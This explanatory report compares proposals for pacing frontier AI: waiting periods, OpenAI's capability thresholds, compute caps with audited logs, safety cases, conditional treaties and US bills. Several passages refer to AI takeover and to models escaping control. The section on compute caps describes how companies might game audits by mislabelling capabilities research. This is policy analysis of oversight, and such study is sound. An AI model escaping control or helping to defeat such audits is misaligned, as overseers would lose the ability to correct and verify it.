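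Two estimates of how much time these measures would gain use the AI Futures Project's modelling. One is by Lifland, and the other is in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The table also includes the project's estimate for a cap on research computing power.

| Measure | AI Futures Project's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
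|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities, perhaps slightly more | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress | – |

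The waits add so little time because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two", and 126 days is about a third of a year. These figures are rough, and they aren't independent because both groups rely on the same family of models, which had to be revised heavily in November. Still, in both groups' figures, a two-week wait changes the schedule by weeks.

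Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the level he fears, so the waits would total 84 days. Lifland is more positive, calling Anthropic's commitment "non-negligible" and seeing value in practising the technique, but he wants a much longer wait.

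The wording also leaves gaps. Lifland generously assumed that the 60- to 90-day rule would cover every incremental improvement, but Amodei's text covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps, unless the regulator compared each one with a fixed earlier model. Anthropic's promise covers only its own research, so if it sold a new model during the two weeks, a rival could use that model to improve the rival's own systems.

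### OpenAI's successive thresholds

OpenAI announced its plan on the same day as Amodei. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the plan's two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

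OpenAI's limit would stay in place until the company had shown that it could safely continue, whereas Amodei's wait ends on a set date unless an agency extends it. On paper, OpenAI's limit is much stricter. It protects against a danger that persists after public attention fades, and it gives companies a reason to invest in safety research, because they could not advance without it.

But the plan does not yet contain a working trigger. The first threshold is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by pretraining loss. Constantin notes that the company does not give a number for the first threshold, say who would check compliance or specify a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if negotiations follow, since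 the companies would have to agree on a number anyway. But the plan cannot bind anyone until somebody fills in those details.

It is also unclear what a sufficient demonstration would look like. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. The company calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

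### Why the AI Futures Project prefers a cap

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives the AI Futures Project's case against waiting for such demonstrations. Under the scheme he criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will neither cause harm nor escape control, and must halt development if it cannot convince them. He thinks nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies would probably carry on as before, but with the auditors' approval. Auditors could also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

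His other main objection would apply even if the auditors had a perfect test of whether deploying a model was dangerous. Spies could steal a company's algorithms before it deployed anything. Companies might also release fewer models to avoid being blocked, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

Westover concedes that, ideally, a competent organisation would continuously decide how much AI research to allow, and of what type. Such an organisation would update its probabilities and have the power to act on them. He rejects this as a practical policy because people could not agree on it or write it into law.

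As a stopgap, he suggests simpler rules. One would forbid companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. Another would ban spending on computing power for that research, or cap it at 10 per cent of its level at the end of 2026.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to research on making models more capable. In its illustration, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for this research and 19 per cent for serving customers. The cap would move most of the research share to serving customers, safety research and filters against misuse. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15 per cent would produce a year's delay. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up something more durable.

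A company would show compliance by logging every job on its chips, classifying each one and publishing the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In the longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen describe extra checks that they think could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If that meant 6 per cent of all computing power, a company with a 15 per cent cap could be using 21 per cent. They also warn of deception by executives and of companies gaming the measure, particularly by labelling capabilities research as something else.

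How well a cap works depends on what drives AI progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If a company cut research from 64 to 15 per cent of its computing power, progress would fall to about 52 per cent of its earlier rate, even with no loss of labour. The fall could be larger, because AI workers need chips too. After allowing for growth in research computing power, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80 per cent. If he is right, caps look better relative to waiting periods, which mainly weaken AI labour.

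Caps on AI R&D compute and waiting periods are compatible. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the immediate slowdown from a cap with the longer-lasting effects of a waiting period.

A cap fixes the rule before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds in a model that committing early to fixed shares has little downside, unless safety research also makes models more capable. The model gives less support to cutting capabilities research. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 14 per cent, and the best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage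 point. The case for a cap could still hold, because the model limits in advance how long anyone may delay a capability, which rules out the long slowdowns that Westover and his colleagues want.

### The designs compared

The table applies the four questions about unnecessary action, missed dangers, gaming and accountability to the general designs and the three proposals.

| Design | Unnecessary action | What it can miss | How people could game it | Can outsiders hold anyone to it? |
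|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory review | Rare, because reviewers can clear harmless models | Dangerous models that reviewers clear by mistake | Choose friendly reviewers or an easy question | They can check that a review happened, but hardly that it was sound |
| Panel's probability | Depends on the members' priors | Dangers the members underrate | Choose the members or the evidence | Yes, if the panel is independent and publishes its estimate |
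| Graded responses | More frequent, but cheap on the low rungs | A jump past several rungs | Dispute the wording of each rung | Yes, if each rung has a clear test |
| Restriction that expires | Stops on a set date | Danger that lasts longer than the restriction | Obstruct the renewal | Only until it expires |
| Amodei's waiting period | Delays harmless and dangerous models alike | Progress made with older models | Improve models in small steps | Yes, if auditors can see how the company uses its models |
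| OpenAI's successive thresholds | Unknown until someone sets the thresholds | Harm below the first threshold | Present a weak case for the safeguards | Not yet |
| Cap on research computing power | Constant, even if the danger is absent | Better algorithms and misuse of existing models | Label capabilities research as safety work | Yes, if auditors can verify the logs |

The designs that outsiders can check most easily also restrict harmless models most often. A cap or a waiting period applies without any agreement about whether a particular model is dangerous, so it slows safe and unsafe models equally.

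### Whether the brakes would work in time

Westover compares safety-case pacing to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. Even a driver who can see the edge should brake early, because the brakes may be weaker than expected.

Häggström compared the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down is not enough and the only safe course is to stop. The comparison applies to any trigger set close to the danger. A buffer between the two leaves time to stop only if someone knows roughly where the danger begins and how fast AI development is approaching it.

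A company can sometimes slow down quickly on its own, as OpenAI did in September, but a slowdown of many months needs rivals and governments to cooperate. Westover thinks this cooperation would be very hard to arrange at the last minute. He adds that outsiders find a promise to stop later hard to believe, and that a company shows it is serious by accepting the disadvantages of slowing down now.

Early restrictions also slow development unnecessarily if the danger turns out to be distant or absent. A cap imposed in January 2027 would slow a developer for a year even if its models were harmless throughout.

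### The case against pacing

Critics of pacing object first that it would delay the benefits of advanced AI. IFP expects these to include faster growth and new cures, and holds that nobody should decide lightly to slow AI down. A measure that cut the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 14 per cent, as in Gan's model, would be justified only if a catastrophe were at least nine times as bad as the harm the measure caused. Most people would agree that human extinction is that bad, but they may doubt that the measure would reduce the risk so much.

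Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains about pacing that "no one knows what that means". Without an agreed mechanism, supporters can claim benefits that would not materialise and opponents can attack policies that nobody proposed. He considers a complete pause a blunder if developers later have to resume from a worse position. But he expects governments to try pacing soon and wants better mechanisms ready when they do. IFP similarly fears that a government without a prepared plan would react to an incident with something crude, such as a ban on data centres.

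The strategic objection is that China would catch up. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's real advantage is its AI computing power, which is about nine times China's and will matter more as AI takes over research and other work. He acknowledges that the argument could weaken if China pooled its chips or export controls failed. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

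These replies support a slowdown of months better than one of years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

### Conditional treaties

Governments could sign an agreement whose limits take effect only under a stated condition. The condition might concern who has joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 named states to ratify it before it takes effect, so any one of them can block it, and it is still not in force. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed only eleven ratifications from countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals, and it took effect in 1989.

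This type of condition lets a country promise restraint without risking being the only one to keep the promise. In an AI treaty, a condition based on shares of computing power would need careful wording. If the United States has nine times China's computing power, a treaty that requires its members to hold 90 per cent of the two countries' total would take effect even if only the United States joined.

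The condition could also be a milestone, such as AI automating most AI research. Countries that disagree about the danger might accept a milestone more readily, for the same reasons that a sceptical official might accept a decisive tripwire. But they would have to build the means of verification before anyone reached it. IFP recommends that the United States start immediately by developing joint guidelines with China and funding prototypes of a fully verifiable data centre.

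Lifland would prefer the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, then negotiate, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. This would give up part of America's lead while the talks continued. Anthropic's current policy puts the condition before the restriction. Its strongest promises apply only once its competitors are far behind or have acted responsibly, which leaves the public exposed until then.

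Neither the United States nor China has yet agreed to limit how fast its companies develop AI. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which could help with verification but does not restrict anyone.

### Bills before the US Congress

Three bills would give the federal government its own triggers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December, when none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

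| Bill | What triggers action | Who judges the model | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | A plan to release an advanced model | Independent organisations test it and the government approves it | No release without approval |
| Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Evidence that a model is dangerous | Independent organisations test it and the government can block it | Release goes ahead, with no binding federal safety standards |
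| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | A plan to deploy a model inside or outside the company | Government evaluators based in the company test it and the commerce secretary can block it | Release goes ahead if the model meets federal standards and the secretary does not object |

MONITOR has the firmest default, but it applies to releases, so it would do less about models that a company uses only for its own research. SAFE covers those models too, and is the only one of the three to address pacing directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. The center could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Much like Amodei's waiting period, the draft defines the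 agency's power in advance but lets the agency decide the numbers.

Of the three bills, SAFE has one Republican backer and the other two currently have none. The original FRONTIER Act of July was bipartisan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that varied with a developer's size, and uniform national standards meant to avoid differing state laws. By December, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

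Anthropic's position has also shifted. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a leaked draft bill that the company had circulated to lawmakers in October. He considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they already were. Six weeks later, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block both commercial releases and internal training, under a defined procedure. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability.

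The executive branch is moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Most of SAFE's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If the president signed the bill on the first day of 2027, they would start in July 2028. Every contributor to the AI Futures Project's November forecast thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist before then. The exception is the commerce secretary's power to order an emergency halt, which would apply almost immediately. Until the rest of the law took effect, the secretary could stop a developer but would have few of the evaluations and standards meant to guide that decision.
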